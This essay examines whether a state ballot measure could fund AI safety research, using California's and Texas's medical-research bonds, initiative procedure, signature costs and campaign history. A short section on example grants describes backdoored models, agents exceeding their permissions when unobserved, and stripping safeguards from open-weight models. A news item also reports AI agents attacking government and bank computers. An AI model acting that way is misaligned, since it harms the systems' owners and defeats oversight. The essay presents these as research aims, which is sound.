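# Could a State Ballot Measure Fund AI Safety Research?

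## Research institutes created by ballot measure, and the same idea for AI safety

Voters in two American states have used ballot measures to set up large public institutes, each for a single field of research. Californians approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and Texans approved up to $3 billion for cancer research in 2007. Both institutes still award grants, and voters in both states have since approved more money for them. In principle, a state could use the same method to fund AI safety research, which is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems reliable and under human control.

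### Ballot measures and state bonds

A ballot measure is a proposed law, constitutional amendment or bond that voters approve or reject directly. There are no federal ballot measures, according to the *Ballot measure* entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, so anyone who wants to use one has to work state by state.

Most measures reach the ballot by one of two routes. In a citizen initiative, private proponents write a proposal, which goes to a vote if they collect enough valid voter signatures on a petition. In a legislative referral, which is possible in all fifty states, the legislature puts a proposal on the ballot without a petition. Ballotpedia counts 26 states that allow citizen petitions of some kind, but only 21 let citizens propose an ordinary statute and only 18 a constitutional amendment. In some of these states, the proposal goes first to the legislature,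 which can enact it outright.

Whether a measure reaches the ballot by initiative or by legislative referral affects who controls it. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* notes that California legislators cannot change a law passed by initiative without asking voters again, unless the initiative lets them. An initiative's drafters therefore decide how much say later legislators will have over it. A referral needs supporters in the legislature from the start, and they will want to help write the text.

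Both institutes got their money from general obligation bonds, which the state repays over decades, with interest, from its general revenue. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on fiscal matters, estimates in its *Overview of State Bond Debt* (2026) that a 30-year bond at 4 percent interest costs about 15 percent more, after inflation, than paying cash. California's constitution requires voters to approve most new bonds, so a large research bond there ends up on the ballot whether citizens or legislators propose it.

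States mostly borrow for things that last about as long as the debt, such as bridges, dams and schools. Sarah Hill, a political scientist at California State University, Fullerton, called bond money for research "kind of unusual" in CBS News' *California Prop. 38 to use bond money to fund immunology research*. Research grants also bring in too little money to repay much of the debt. By 2020 California had collected about $350,000 from inventions produced by its $3 billion stem cell programme, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 14* (2020).

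### CIRM and CPRIT

California voters created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) in November 2004 by passing Proposition 71, a citizen initiative. The measure also wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution and authorised $3 billion in general obligation bonds to fund the institute, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)*. CIRM's *Our History* puts the yes vote at 59 percent and describes the money as filling a gap in research funding. A board of 29 researchers, business leaders and patient advocates set policy and allocated the grants. Three working groups advised the board, and a separate committee reviewed the finances.

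The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes Proposition 71 as a ten-year programme, but the money lasted longer. The board first met in 2005, and CIRM made its first awards in 2006. By June 2020, about $30 million remained for grants and the staff had shrunk from a peak of more than 50 to 35. That November, voters approved Proposition 14, which authorised a further $5.5 billion in bonds. The state may sell no more than $540 million of these bonds a year, which spreads the sales over at least 11 years. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that repaying them would cost about $260 million a year for some thirty years, a total of $7.8 billion, including $2.3 billion in interest.

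The Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) began instead with the legislature, where two-thirds of each chamber had to approve a constitutional amendment, Proposition 15, before it could go to voters. Just over 61 percent of voters approved it in November 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Proposition 15, Cancer Prevention and Research Institute Amendment (2007)*. The amendment provided for the institute and up to $3 billion in bonds. In 2019 the legislature asked voters to double that limit. The House backed the request 130 to 15, the Senate backed it unanimously, and 64 percent of voters approved it, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Proposition 6, Cancer Prevention and Research Institute Bonds Amendment (2019)*. The new limit is $6 billion, with at most $300 million in bonds in any one year, under the Texas Legislature's *H.J.R. No. 12* (2019). CPRIT (2026) reports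 $4.2 billion in 2,285 projects through May 2026.

When the Houston Chronicle endorsed CPRIT's 2019 extension, it recalled allegations of mismanagement in 2012 but credited the institute with tighter financial controls since then. Despite the allegations, voters approved the extension by a slightly larger majority than they had given the original measure.

### What the two institutes share

States set most of their spending one budget at a time, but CIRM and CPRIT each received a sum meant to last a decade or more. A laboratory head who hires a doctoral student for five years can therefore expect the funder to exist when the student finishes. CPRIT has awarded less than its limit, however. By Ballotpedia's figures, it awarded $2.26 billion between September 2009 and February 2019, or about $240 million a year against a permitted $300 million.

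Each institute is also a dedicated grant-making body for a single field. The Austin Chronicle, which took no side on the 2019 extension, asked why the state should have a stand-alone agency instead of adequately funding the medical schools and hospitals that now compete for the agency's grants. The same question applies to AI safety. One answer is that a dedicated body can recruit reviewers who know the field, while a university that receives general funding has no obligation to spend any of it on that field.

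Bonds also partly protect the grants from yearly budget decisions. Once voters have authorised the money, stem cell grants do not have to compete each year with schools and prisons, though the bond repayments do, because they come out of the same general revenue. Grants in Texas are less protected because legislators kept more control. The state constitution provides that the legislature "may authorize" the bonds by ordinary law, and in 2019 CPRIT had statutory approval to make awards only through fiscal 2022.

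### What AI safety research covers

AI safety research is research on making AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse, and on measuring whether they are. It is needed because of how developers build the most capable systems. They train a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, on enormous quantities of text and other data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it performs well. Because developers don't write the rules by which the model answers a question or operates a computer, they can observe what it does but can't simply read from its parameters why it does it or what it will do in untested situations.

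AI safety has become a practical matter for state governments. In autumn 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a panel of experts after AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the computers of governments, banks and companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A grant could fund a test in which a university team trains a hidden fault into a model and a second team tries to find it by examining the model's internal activity. The fault might be a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Repeating the test with many faults would give a detection rate for each inspection method.

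Another grant might pay for a simulated company network where an AI agent gets ordinary office work and permission to use only some of the machines. The researchers would count how often the agent goes beyond its permission and test whether it does so more often when there is no sign that anyone is checking.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. A developer may train such a model to refuse requests for help making a toxin, but someone with a copy can train it further until it complies. A grant could fund research on safeguards that survive further training, along with a test in which hired attackers try to remove them using a fixed amount of computing power.

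These projects produce methods and measurements that regulators or companies might use, but they are not regulation. The distinction matters because "AI safety" in state politics usually means rules for companies, often about children and chatbots.

### An illustrative measure

For the arithmetic, suppose a state sells $3 billion in general obligation bonds and spends $300 million a year for ten years on AI safety grants. This illustrative measure, which nobody has proposed, takes its figures from the precedents. Californians and Texans each authorised $3 billion the first time, and CPRIT's bonds are limited to $300 million a year.

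CPRIT's average grant up to early 2019 was $1.65 million. At that size, $300 million would cover about 180 grants a year. That is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for AI safety, where project costs will differ from those in cancer research. Some projects need little more than salaries, and others need a great deal of computing.

The illustrative measure also slightly overstates research funding because it counts every dollar as a grant. Proposition 14 allows CIRM to spend up to 7.5 percent of its bond funds on administration, and the same share here would take $22.5 million from each year's $300 million. Proposition 14 also had the state pay the first five years' interest from the bond proceeds, which left less for research.

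### No such measure exists yet

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have a filed or qualified ballot measure to fund AI safety research. News and web searches found none, and no proposal for one since October. News outlets might not yet have covered a measure filed in the last few weeks, so this finding is more certain for the 2026 election than for the next one.

Proponents filed five AI initiatives in California ahead of the 2026 election, all concerning regulation or oversight. Two included AI safety funds, but neither fund was a research programme. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, one measure's "California AI Safety Fund" would have been used only to administer that measure's provisions. The office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025) describes the other fund as a children's AI safety fund to support state oversight and implementation.

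In November 2026, Newsom's panel recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public cloud computing initiative. The governor has presented the panel's recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, so they would go through the legislature. The surcharge would pay for computing, which is useful to safety researchers, but not for research grants.

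A general science bond is the closest in form to a ballot measure for AI safety research. California's legislature has referred a $7.5 billion bond to the March 2028 ballot to fund a new state agency, the California Foundation for Science and Health Research. The agency would make grants and loans in public health, climate science, agriculture and other areas, and panels of scientists would review the proposals, according to La Nación's *$7.5B plan for California science agency free from Trump's influence*. The article doesn't list AI safety among the fields. It is worth finding out whether "other areas" could include it, because seeking a share of this bond would cost advocates far less than running their own campaign.

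### Four conditions

For an AI safety bond to do any good, it must qualify for the ballot, win the vote and raise the money, and the money must be spent usefully. If each step had a 75% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.75^4, or about 32%.

To qualify for the ballot, a measure needs a petition drive or a legislature willing to refer it. A proposal for a pandemic prevention institute, which is closer in spirit to AI safety than stem cell research is, never reached California's voters. Californians did approve $8.4 billion for immunology research in November 2026, as CBS News' *California voters pass Prop. 38, authorizing state bonds for immunology medical research* reported. Winning therefore looks more plausible than it might have a year ago, at least for research bonds in general. But immunology research promises treatments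 to people who are ill, and AI safety research does not.

A ballot measure also has to get money to researchers while it can still make a difference. CIRM made its first awards two years after the vote that created it. A delay that long matters more in AI than in stem cell biology, because a study of a leading AI model can be out of date before it is published.

The last condition has no counterpart in the medical precedents. A stem cell laboratory can grow the cells it studies, but private companies own most of the leading AI models and decide whether outside researchers see a model's internal workings or only its answers. State bond money would not by itself change that.

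## Getting on the ballot: petitions, legislative referral and their cost

Supporters of an AI safety bond could put it before Californians by petition or persuade the legislature to refer it. At recent prices, a petition drive for the November 2028 election would cost about $10 million, not counting campaign spending. A referral needs no signatures, but two-thirds of each house must vote for it, and legislators decide its size and who can apply for the money. California has recently used both routes for research money. Proponents of the immunology bond that passed in November 2026 collected signatures, while the science bond due in March 2028 is a referral.

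### Filing an initiative

In California, proponents first draft the law they want. They can hire their own lawyers or, with the signatures of 25 voters, ask the legislature's legal office for a draft, according to the Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017). They then send the text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies for the ballot within two years.

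The Attorney General posts the text online for 30 days of public comment. Proponents can revise it during that period and for five days afterwards, as long as the changes stay close to the original subject. After that the wording is fixed, and proponents who notice a mistake while collecting signatures have to start again. For an AI safety measure, the comment period is the last easy chance to find out whether university researchers think the grant rules would work.

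Meanwhile, the Legislative Analyst and the Department of Finance have 50 days from the filing date to estimate the measure's effect on state and local budgets. The Attorney General then has up to 15 days to write a title and summary, which must include the fiscal estimate in bold type. Every page that voters sign must carry this text, and the proponents have no say in its wording.

The fiscal estimate could put off some signers of an AI safety petition. The California Secretary of State (2026), who runs the state's elections, published an estimate that repaying the $8.4 billion immunology bond would cost about $500 million a year for 25 years. On the same terms, the illustrative $3 billion measure would cost about $180 million a year. According to the immunology bond's summary, the state might recover some or all of the cost if discoveries generated revenue. AI safety research produces fewer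 things to sell, so the summary of an AI safety measure might not include a similar statement.

### Collecting and checking signatures

Circulators can start collecting signatures only after the Attorney General issues the title and summary, and they have at most 180 days from that date. Once proponents have a quarter of the signatures they need, they must notify the Secretary of State, and committees of both houses then hold joint public hearings. Legislators can't amend the measure or keep it off the ballot, but the hearings would give AI companies and taxpayer groups a platform months before the main campaign.

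County officials first count all the signatures. If the total reaches the requirement, they draw a random sample and check whether the signers are registered voters, as the California Secretary of State explains. They use the sample to project the number of valid signatures on the whole petition. If the projection is above 110 percent of the requirement, the measure is immediately eligible for the ballot. If it is below 95 percent, the measure fails. Otherwise, the counties have to check every signature, which takes months.

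In 2026, a proposed statute could qualify on the signature sample alone only if the sample indicated at least 601,317 valid signatures in total, according to Lassen News' *Secretary of State announces new measure eligible for November 2026 General Election* (2026).

Campaigns collect many more signatures than the law requires. According to Ballotpedia (2026), a health care workers' union announced in April 2026 that it had more than 1.5 million signatures for a constitutional amendment to impose a one-time tax on billionaires. The amendment needed 874,641.

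An eligible measure may still not appear on the ballot. Its proponents can withdraw it until 5 p.m. on the 131st day before the general election, when the Secretary of State certifies the list of measures, according to the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics*. In 2026 that day was 25 June. An initiative to restrict political spending by health care unions became eligible on 5 June but was not on the certified list, so its proponents probably withdrew it.

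Proponents can use the withdrawal period to bargain with the legislature. Once its signatures were verified, an AI safety campaign could offer to withdraw its bond measure if the legislature referred a smaller one to voters or put money for grants in the state budget. A budget appropriation could reach researchers sooner than bond money and would save the campaign the cost of persuading voters. But a later legislature could cut the appropriation, and the campaign would not recover the money it had already spent on signatures.

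### How many signatures 2028 will require

An initiative statute needs valid signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in the most recent election for that office, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. For 2026, the requirements were 546,651 and 874,641 signatures. The November 2026 election sets new figures for 2028.

La Nación's *Xavier Becerra, gobernador electo de California* (2026) reports an Associated Press count of 18 November that gave Becerra, the winner, 8,654,196 votes, or 65.6 percent, with about 98 percent of ballots counted. That implies about 13.2 million votes for governor at that point, and about 13.5 million once the remaining ballots are included. A statute for 2028 would then need about 670,000 valid signatures and a constitutional amendment about 1.08 million. The California Secretary of State (2026) has until 11 December to certify the results,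 so the official numbers may differ slightly.

The estimate for a statute is about 23 percent above the 2026 requirement. It would be the highest requirement in any election year since at least 2005, judging by Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs*, where the previous peak was 623,212 in 2020 and 2022. For a 2028 statute to qualify on the random sample alone, the sample would have to project about 740,000 valid signatures. If the campaign exceeded the requirement by the same margin that the billionaire tax's backers announced, it would submit about 1.15 million signatures in all.

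An AI safety bond could be a statute, like the immunology bond, rather than a constitutional amendment. Proposition 71 amended the constitution to protect stem cell research, which was politically controversial at the time. AI safety research faces no comparable threat of a ban. An amendment would require about 400,000 more valid signatures and give an AI safety institute little that it couldn't get from a statute.

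### What the petition drive would cost

Ballotpedia measures the cost of a petition drive per required signature, dividing the money spent by the number of valid signatures the law requires. This figure already includes the cost of surplus signatures, so it needs no added margin for invalid ones. The five California initiatives of 2024 cost an average of $15.08 per required signature. The table applies that price to the old and new requirements.

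| | Statute | Constitutional amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures required in 2026 | 546,651 | 874,641 |
| Cost at $15.08 each | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |
| Valid signatures required in 2028 (estimate) | 670,000 | 1.08 million |
| Cost at $15.08 each | $10.1 million | $16.3 million |

The price could easily be different in 2028. Ballotpedia's California figures end in 2024, when individual drives cost between $13.59 and $18.19 per required signature. At $18.19, the signature drive for a 2028 statute would cost $12.2 million. In 2022, two campaigns paid more than $21 per required signature, which would raise the cost to over $14 million. Campaigns compete for the same paid circulators, so the price probably depends partly on how many other petitions are circulating at the same time.

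Earlier research measures are a poor guide to current costs because signature prices have risen so fast. The average price per signature was $6.07 in 2018, $7.22 in 2020 and $16.18 in 2022. The drive for Proposition 14, which renewed CIRM's funding in 2020, cost $4.1 million. At the 2024 price, the same number of signatures would have cost $9.4 million.

Volunteers can reduce the cost of collecting signatures, but they rarely eliminate it in a large state. Two of the 53 initiative campaigns with cost data in Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2024* relied entirely on volunteers. One needed 62,895 signatures in Idaho, and the other needed 17,509 in South Dakota. An AI safety campaign in California would need more than ten times Idaho's number. A large union might collect a good part of that itself, but AI safety has no membership organisation of that size, so the campaign would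 have to pay people to collect most of its signatures.

Gathering signatures is also only part of a campaign's spending. Nationwide, initiative campaigns in 2024 raised $758.5 million by late October and spent $172 million, or 23 percent of that, on signatures. If an AI safety campaign followed that pattern and spent $10 million on its petition drive, it would raise over $40 million in total. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the average covers initiatives on subjects as different as abortion and hunting.

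### The calendar for November 2028

California initiatives have appeared only on general election ballots since July 2011, according to the Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. The earliest regular date for an AI safety initiative is therefore 7 November 2028. The 131st day before that election is 29 June 2028.

The practical deadlines are much earlier because counties need time to check signatures. For 2026, the Secretary of State suggested submitting signatures by 12 January if a full check was likely and by 17 April if a random sample would be enough, according to Ballotpedia's *California Independence Plebiscite Initiative (2026)*. The 2028 dates in the table keep the same spacing and allow 180 days for circulation and, before that, 65 days for the fiscal estimate and title.

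| Step | If a random sample is enough | Allowing for a full check |
|---|---|---|
| File the text with the Attorney General | 20 August 2027 | 17 May 2027 |
| Attorney General issues title and summary | 24 October 2027 | 21 July 2027 |
| Submit signatures to the counties | 21 April 2028 | 17 January 2028 |
| Last day to withdraw; state certifies measures | 29 June 2028 | 29 June 2028 |
| Election | 7 November 2028 | 7 November 2028 |

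These are estimates, and the Secretary of State's calendar for 2028 will replace them. A campaign could file later and collect signatures faster, but it would have less time to recover from a slow start. Proponents who begin in December 2026 have five to eight months to agree on a text and find a sponsor. That is a short time for a field that has never run a ballot campaign. Backers of the pandemic prevention institute missed their deadline for 2022.

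Californians will vote on the science bond on 7 March 2028, about six weeks before an AI safety campaign that relied on a random sample would submit its signatures. By then, the campaign would have spent most of its petition money.

If the science bond passed, some voters might feel in November that they had already paid for research that year. If it failed, a narrower bond for a less familiar subject would look unlikely to pass. Either way, the proponents could still withdraw by 29 June and avoid paying for the autumn campaign.

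### The single-subject rule

An initiative that covers more than one subject can't go to the voters or have any effect, so a sponsor can't broaden the appeal of an AI safety bond by adding money for schools or children's hospitals.

Conditions on how recipients use the research money look safer under the single-subject rule. The immunology measure required recipients of its bond money to sell the resulting drugs in California for 20 percent below the national average price, and it still reached the ballot. That is weaker evidence than a court ruling, but it suggests that terms attached to grants don't automatically count as a separate subject. An AI safety bond could similarly require grant recipients to publish their test methods.

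A clause forcing AI companies to give grant recipients access to their models would be riskier because it would regulate companies that take no state money. Its drafters could argue that funding and access both serve one subject, AI safety research, and a court might agree. If it didn't, the entire measure, including the bond, would be invalid under the single-subject rule.

### Changing the law after voters pass it

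A ten-year AI research programme would have to adapt to large changes in the technology. If a 2028 measure limited grants to studies of large language models, and developers were building their leading systems in some other way by 2033, the institute would have to turn down the most relevant proposals. Correcting that limit could take another statewide vote, because legislators can't amend a voter-approved initiative unless it allows them to.

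The drafters could avoid the problem by including permission to amend the measure, as the science bond does. Its enacted text, available on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 895*, 2026), lets legislators amend the law by a two-thirds vote of each house with the governor's signature. Their changes must be "consistent with and further the intent of this act", so opponents could sue if legislators tried to move the money to road repairs.

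Drafters also have to choose between defining AI safety research narrowly in the law and using a broad phrase that lets a board set priorities. Under a broad phrase, universities might apply for money to do ordinary machine learning research relabelled as safety work, and a sympathetic board might pay for it. A narrow definition protects against that but goes out of date sooner. The best option is probably a fairly narrow definition that legislators can update, with the board free to choose among projects but not to change what the money is for.

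### States without a citizen initiative

In about half the states, supporters would have no petition route at all. The table sorts the states by what citizens can propose.

| What citizens can propose by petition | States |
|---|---|
| Statutes and constitutional amendments | Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota |
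| Statutes only | Alaska, Idaho, Maine, Utah, Washington, Wyoming |
| Constitutional amendments only | Florida, Illinois, Mississippi |
| Only the repeal of laws the legislature has passed | Maryland, New Mexico |
| Nothing statewide | The other 24 states, including Texas and New York |

In Illinois, citizens can propose only amendments about the structure and procedures of the legislature, so they could not propose a research bond. Mississippi's supreme court voided that state's initiative process in 2021. In Texas, supporters would have to persuade two-thirds of each chamber to put a measure on the ballot, as CPRIT's supporters did.

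Petition drives are much cheaper in some of the smaller states. In 2024 the average drive cost $1.3 million in Massachusetts and $1.5 million in both Colorado and Washington, compared with $8.5 million in California. Most of the saving comes from lower signature requirements. The cost per required signature was $14.80 in Massachusetts, nearly the same as in California.

A smaller state also has a smaller budget from which to repay bonds, so a cheaper petition there would probably lead to a smaller programme. But a modest measure in Massachusetts, which has several leading computer science departments, might suit a sponsor who wanted to test the idea with voters for less than $2 million in petition costs. Florida would be a poor choice because its two petition drives in 2024 cost an average of $20.6 million, and its citizens can propose only constitutional amendments.

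### A science bond by referral

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed a research bond in January 2026 in response to federal cuts in research funding. The University of California sponsored the bill, Senate Bill 895. According to CalMatters, the bond began at $23 billion, fell to $12 billion, was down to $5 billion at one point and ended at $7.5 billion.

The Senate passed the $12 billion version on 27 May 2026, when Wiener still hoped to get it on that November's ballot (Brumer 2026, *California Senate passes UC-sponsored bill proposing $12B research bond*). The vote was 29 to 9. The bill then missed the June deadline for the ballot and appeared to have failed.

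Wiener revived the bond measure in the last days of the session, after the governor and legislative leaders had agreed on a smaller bond (The Bond Buyer, *California lawmaker tries to revive bond measure with session ending*). The Assembly approved it 60 to 6 (Daily Bruin, 2026). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's version 28 to 9 on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

The bill needed two-thirds of the Senate, or 27 of the 40 senators, and passed with only one vote to spare, even though it had almost 50 co-authors and the support of the University of California. A bond for AI safety alone would start with fewer supporters, and AI companies might lobby against it.

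A referral saves a campaign about $10 million in petition costs, but its supporters give up control over the amount. Wiener's bond shrank by two-thirds in eight months. The immunology initiative went to voters in the same year with its full $8.4 billion. That was more for one area of medicine than the legislature agreed to spend on all the fields in Wiener's bond combined. A wealthy sponsor who cares about the size and terms of a programme has a good reason to pay for signatures.

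However, legislators can put a measure before voters sooner than petitioners can. The science bond will appear on a primary ballot, where initiatives are not allowed, and in the same act legislators waived the usual rule on which election a referred measure goes to. In principle, an AI safety referral could reach voters in March 2028, eight months before any initiative.

Such a referral would need the support of Becerra, who takes office as governor on 4 January 2027. AI companies' accountability was on the agenda when he met other newly elected state officials on 17 November, according to La Nación. That suggests an interest in regulation, though it may not extend to funding research.

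### Could AI safety research get money from the science bond?

The act lists 14 fields that the new California Foundation for Science and Health Research could fund, from cancer to earthquakes. An AI safety proposal would be eligible because the list includes "emerging technologies" and is open-ended, although it does not name artificial intelligence. Universities, private companies and independent institutes can apply, so a university department and a non-profit AI testing laboratory in California would both qualify.

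Winning money is harder, because the foundation must give priority to two kinds of work, one of which is research that has suffered from discretionary federal funding cuts. A university team that lost a federal grant for testing AI systems could claim this priority, but a team starting a new line of work on deceptive models could not. This is a serious disadvantage in a young field, where many of the best projects have had no earlier grant.

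The other priority is research that helps grow California's economy and create good jobs. AI safety researchers could argue that hospitals and banks will buy more AI systems once independent tests show the systems are reliable. This argument suits work on reliability better than work on catastrophic misuse, where success means the misuse doesn't happen. Relying on it might also direct grants towards problems that companies already have a commercial reason to solve.

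Reviewers will judge proposals partly on their potential benefit to Californians' health and well-being and to the state's environment. The act lets the foundation's governing council set up one or more expert review panels but doesn't require one for each field. Without an AI safety panel, a proposal in that field might go to reviewers who know medical devices or climate models. They could easily mistake a weak test of an AI agent for a strong one, or the reverse.

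Under the geographical rules, a project with partners outside California is eligible only if it spends at least 75 percent of its award on research in the state. On a $2 million award, a Berkeley laboratory and a partner in Boston could spend at most $500,000 outside California.

A researcher in Berkeley may rent computers in a data centre in another state, and the act doesn't settle whether that rental counts as research activity in California. The answer could decide whether a project that spends half its money on computing is eligible.

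Recipients must also share their data with other researchers and make their publications free to read. Most AI safety work would benefit from this, but a study of how attackers remove safeguards from an open-weight model produces data that attackers could use. The act exempts data whose disclosure could harm national security, and the council would have to decide what this exemption covers.

The most promising part of the act for AI safety is a programme called Cal-ARPA, modelled on the federal agencies that fund high-risk projects with concrete goals. At least 10 percent of the fund, or $750 million, must go to such projects, which are collaborations between universities, companies and government agencies. Annual spending on them can't exceed 1.5 percent of the bond, or $112.5 million. A plan to build a reliable method for detecting hidden faults in AI models would fit the description well,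 as would many projects in energy and medicine.

The sums available for AI safety would probably be small. The act reserves $1 billion for university buildings and at least $250 million for commercialising research, and it allows up to 3 percent for administration. About $6 billion would remain for research in all fields. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the total would be $300 million, as much as the illustrative measure would spend in a single year. A more cautious guess of 1 percent gives $60 million.

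Even $60 million would justify the effort of applying and lobbying. Advocates could start with the council that will set the priorities. It will have 15 members, nine of them appointed by the governor, and no seat is reserved for a computer scientist. Advocates could also ask legislators to amend the act to name AI safety as a field, which would take another two-thirds vote in each house.

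## How medical research measures won: patients, cures and wealthy sponsors

Patients and their families did much of the public advocacy in the campaigns that won bond money for medical research, and a few wealthy sponsors provided most of the campaign money in California. An AI safety campaign might also find a wealthy sponsor, but it would have more trouble finding an equivalent to the patients, because AI safety research doesn't treat a disease that people already have.

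### Proposition 71

In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The research was controversial because scientists obtained the cells by destroying human embryos. Scientists and patients' families who hoped for treatments began looking for money elsewhere.

*Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005) traces part of the coalition behind Proposition 71 to the film producers Janet and Jerry Zucker, who have a child with diabetes. They asked Irving Weissman, a stem cell scientist at Stanford, to explain the research to them, and those conversations led to an advocacy group called CuresNow. Deborah Ortiz, a state senator, suggested that California pay for work that the federal government would not. Robert Klein, a property developer on the board of a diabetes charity, then began leading the ballot campaign.

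Klein had a 14-year-old son with juvenile diabetes and a parent with Alzheimer's disease, according to *Benefits of Stem Cell Bond Issue in Question* in the Los Angeles Times. He also understood bonds because he had helped create California's housing finance agency. When critics asked why one field deserved so much money, he answered that the measure was about "70 different diseases, not one". Voters with a diabetic child and voters with a paralysed brother could both hope it would help their families.

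*The California Stem Cell Initiative* (Adelson and Weinberg, 2010) draws on interviews with 17 people involved with the measure and the institute it created, including supporters, opponents and watchdogs. Even Klein's critics credited him with the win, though they also described him as single-minded and at times autocratic. Ortiz worked with Klein's group for several months, but they split in a struggle over control of the initiative, and the campaign lost its best-placed ally in the legislature.

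Klein's money mattered most at the start, when he gave $2 million of the first $7 million. By the end of August 2004, the campaign had reported more than $10.7 million in donations and its opponents had reported $75,000, according to California Healthline's *Campaigns for, Against Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*. The campaign eventually spent $34.7 million (about $60 million in 2026 prices) and finished almost $6.5 million in debt, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Prop. 71 Campaign Spends nearly $35 million* (2005). Beliefnet (2004) put the opposition's fundraising at about $400,000, nearly half of it from one evangelical millionaire.

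The Los Angeles Times' *State Bets on the Promise of Stem Cell Research* (2004) put Klein's own contribution at more than $3 million, but the newspaper later counted $2.1 million in gifts and loans. Either figure is less than a tenth of the total. Much of the rest came from other wealthy people, including the Microsoft founders Bill Gates and Paul Allen and the venture capitalist John Doerr. California Healthline's *Venture Capitalists Among Largest Donors to Campaign in Favor of Measure* reported that supporters described the large donors as people who had seen these diseases among people they knew or who believed in the research. Klein said the campaign turned down donations from drug and biotech companies that it thought could profit.

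More than 20 Nobel laureates also endorsed the measure, as did Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor, although his party opposed it because of its cost. Weissman and other scientists gave dozens of public talks, in which they warned that the research might be slow.

Adelson and Weinberg attribute the victory to hope for treatments, opposition to Bush's policy and the chance of funding stem cell research as a whole. They surveyed no voters, so this is an informed judgement. Jack Pitney, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, made a similar judgement at the time, crediting "sympathy for people with illness and the spirit of the space program". A campaign for AI safety could appeal to the spirit of the space programme, but it would lack the sympathy for people with illness, which probably mattered more.

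The promise of cures later caused problems. Matthews and Iltis (2015) write in *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* that many patient advocates had backed the research because they were told it would lead to cures. After more than ten years of waiting, many turned to clinics abroad that sold experimental treatments. Klein also promised voters a return on their money, though he knew federal tax law might bar the state from collecting royalties, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Science and Democracy* (2005).

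### Texas in 2007 and California in 2020

The Texas cancer campaign's counterpart to Klein was a celebrity, the cyclist and cancer survivor Lance Armstrong. He lobbied legislators for the cancer institute and toured the state by bus to win votes for it, five years before he lost his Tour de France titles for doping. His foundation and the American Cancer Society supported the measure. The idea came from friends of Ann Richards, a former governor who died of cancer in 2006.

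Texas didn't need a sponsor like Klein, because the legislature put the measure on the ballot and nobody had to pay to gather signatures. Cancer research was also easier to campaign for because it doesn't destroy embryos, so a Republican legislature could support it without offending religious voters.

Klein returned in 2020 with Proposition 14, which renewed California's stem cell bond. Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)* records that the campaign received $19.73 million, including $8.08 million (41 percent) from Klein. About 51 percent of voters approved it, down eight points from 2004.

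Since then, more than a decade of research had produced few cures and little revenue, as KFF Health News' *Californians Asked to Pony Up for Stem Cell Research* noted before the vote. President Barack Obama had begun to lift Bush's restrictions in 2009, so voters no longer had a federal ban to protest. The vote took place during the pandemic, when many people worried about the state's finances. One result can't show which of these mattered most, but it shows that the margin can be small even when patients are still asking for funding and the opposition is weak.

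### Proposition 38

Gary Michelson wrote Proposition 38, the $8.4 billion immunology bond of November 2026, and paid for most of its campaign. He is a retired surgeon who became a billionaire by inventing medical devices. He contributed $45 million, according to state data cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Voters approve Prop. 38 medical research bond measure*. GrowSF's *Prop 38*, a voter guide from a San Francisco political group that urged a no vote, notes that Michelson and Meyer Luskin gave all the money on the state's list of top donors. The two men co-founded a research institute that expected to benefit from the bond.

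Michelson's name does not appear in the supporters' arguments that the state printed for voters. People with closer ties to patients made those arguments, which appear in the California Secretary of State's *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*. Laurie Adami, a cancer survivor from Los Angeles, wrote that immunotherapy had saved her when she was weeks from death. The signers included a nurse, a cancer survivor and board members of charities for Alzheimer's, kidney cancer and ALS, a fatal nerve disease. They told voters that the bond "could save your life and the life of someone you love".

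The measure's text supported that message. Immunology is an abstract word, so the drafters required at least half of the money to fund research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. They also told the council awarding competitive grants to favour projects likely to produce affordable treatments soonest.

Two further provisions appealed to voters as taxpayers and patients. One was the 20 percent discount on resulting drugs, which starts only after a drug's first year on sale. The other was a requirement that recipients pay the state 10 percent of what they earn from their discoveries, which is why supporters called the bond "designed to pay for itself".

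Repayment is unlikely. The bond will cost about $12 billion with interest, so recipients would have to earn $120 billion before the state broke even. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* sets a normal minimum royalty of 10 percent of sales, and at that rate total drug sales would have to reach $1.2 trillion. That is roughly forty years of sales of Keytruda, the best-selling cancer immunotherapy, at its 2024 level of about $29.5 billion. Even so, the voter guide included the promise of repayment, and supporters could repeat it in good conscience because the Legislative Analyst had said the revenue "could be significant".

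Opponents concentrated on who would get the money. Half of it, about $4.2 billion, goes to a single non-profit institute, which the measure describes without naming. To qualify, the institute must meet these conditions, among others:

- It existed on 1 January 2025 and specialises in immunology.
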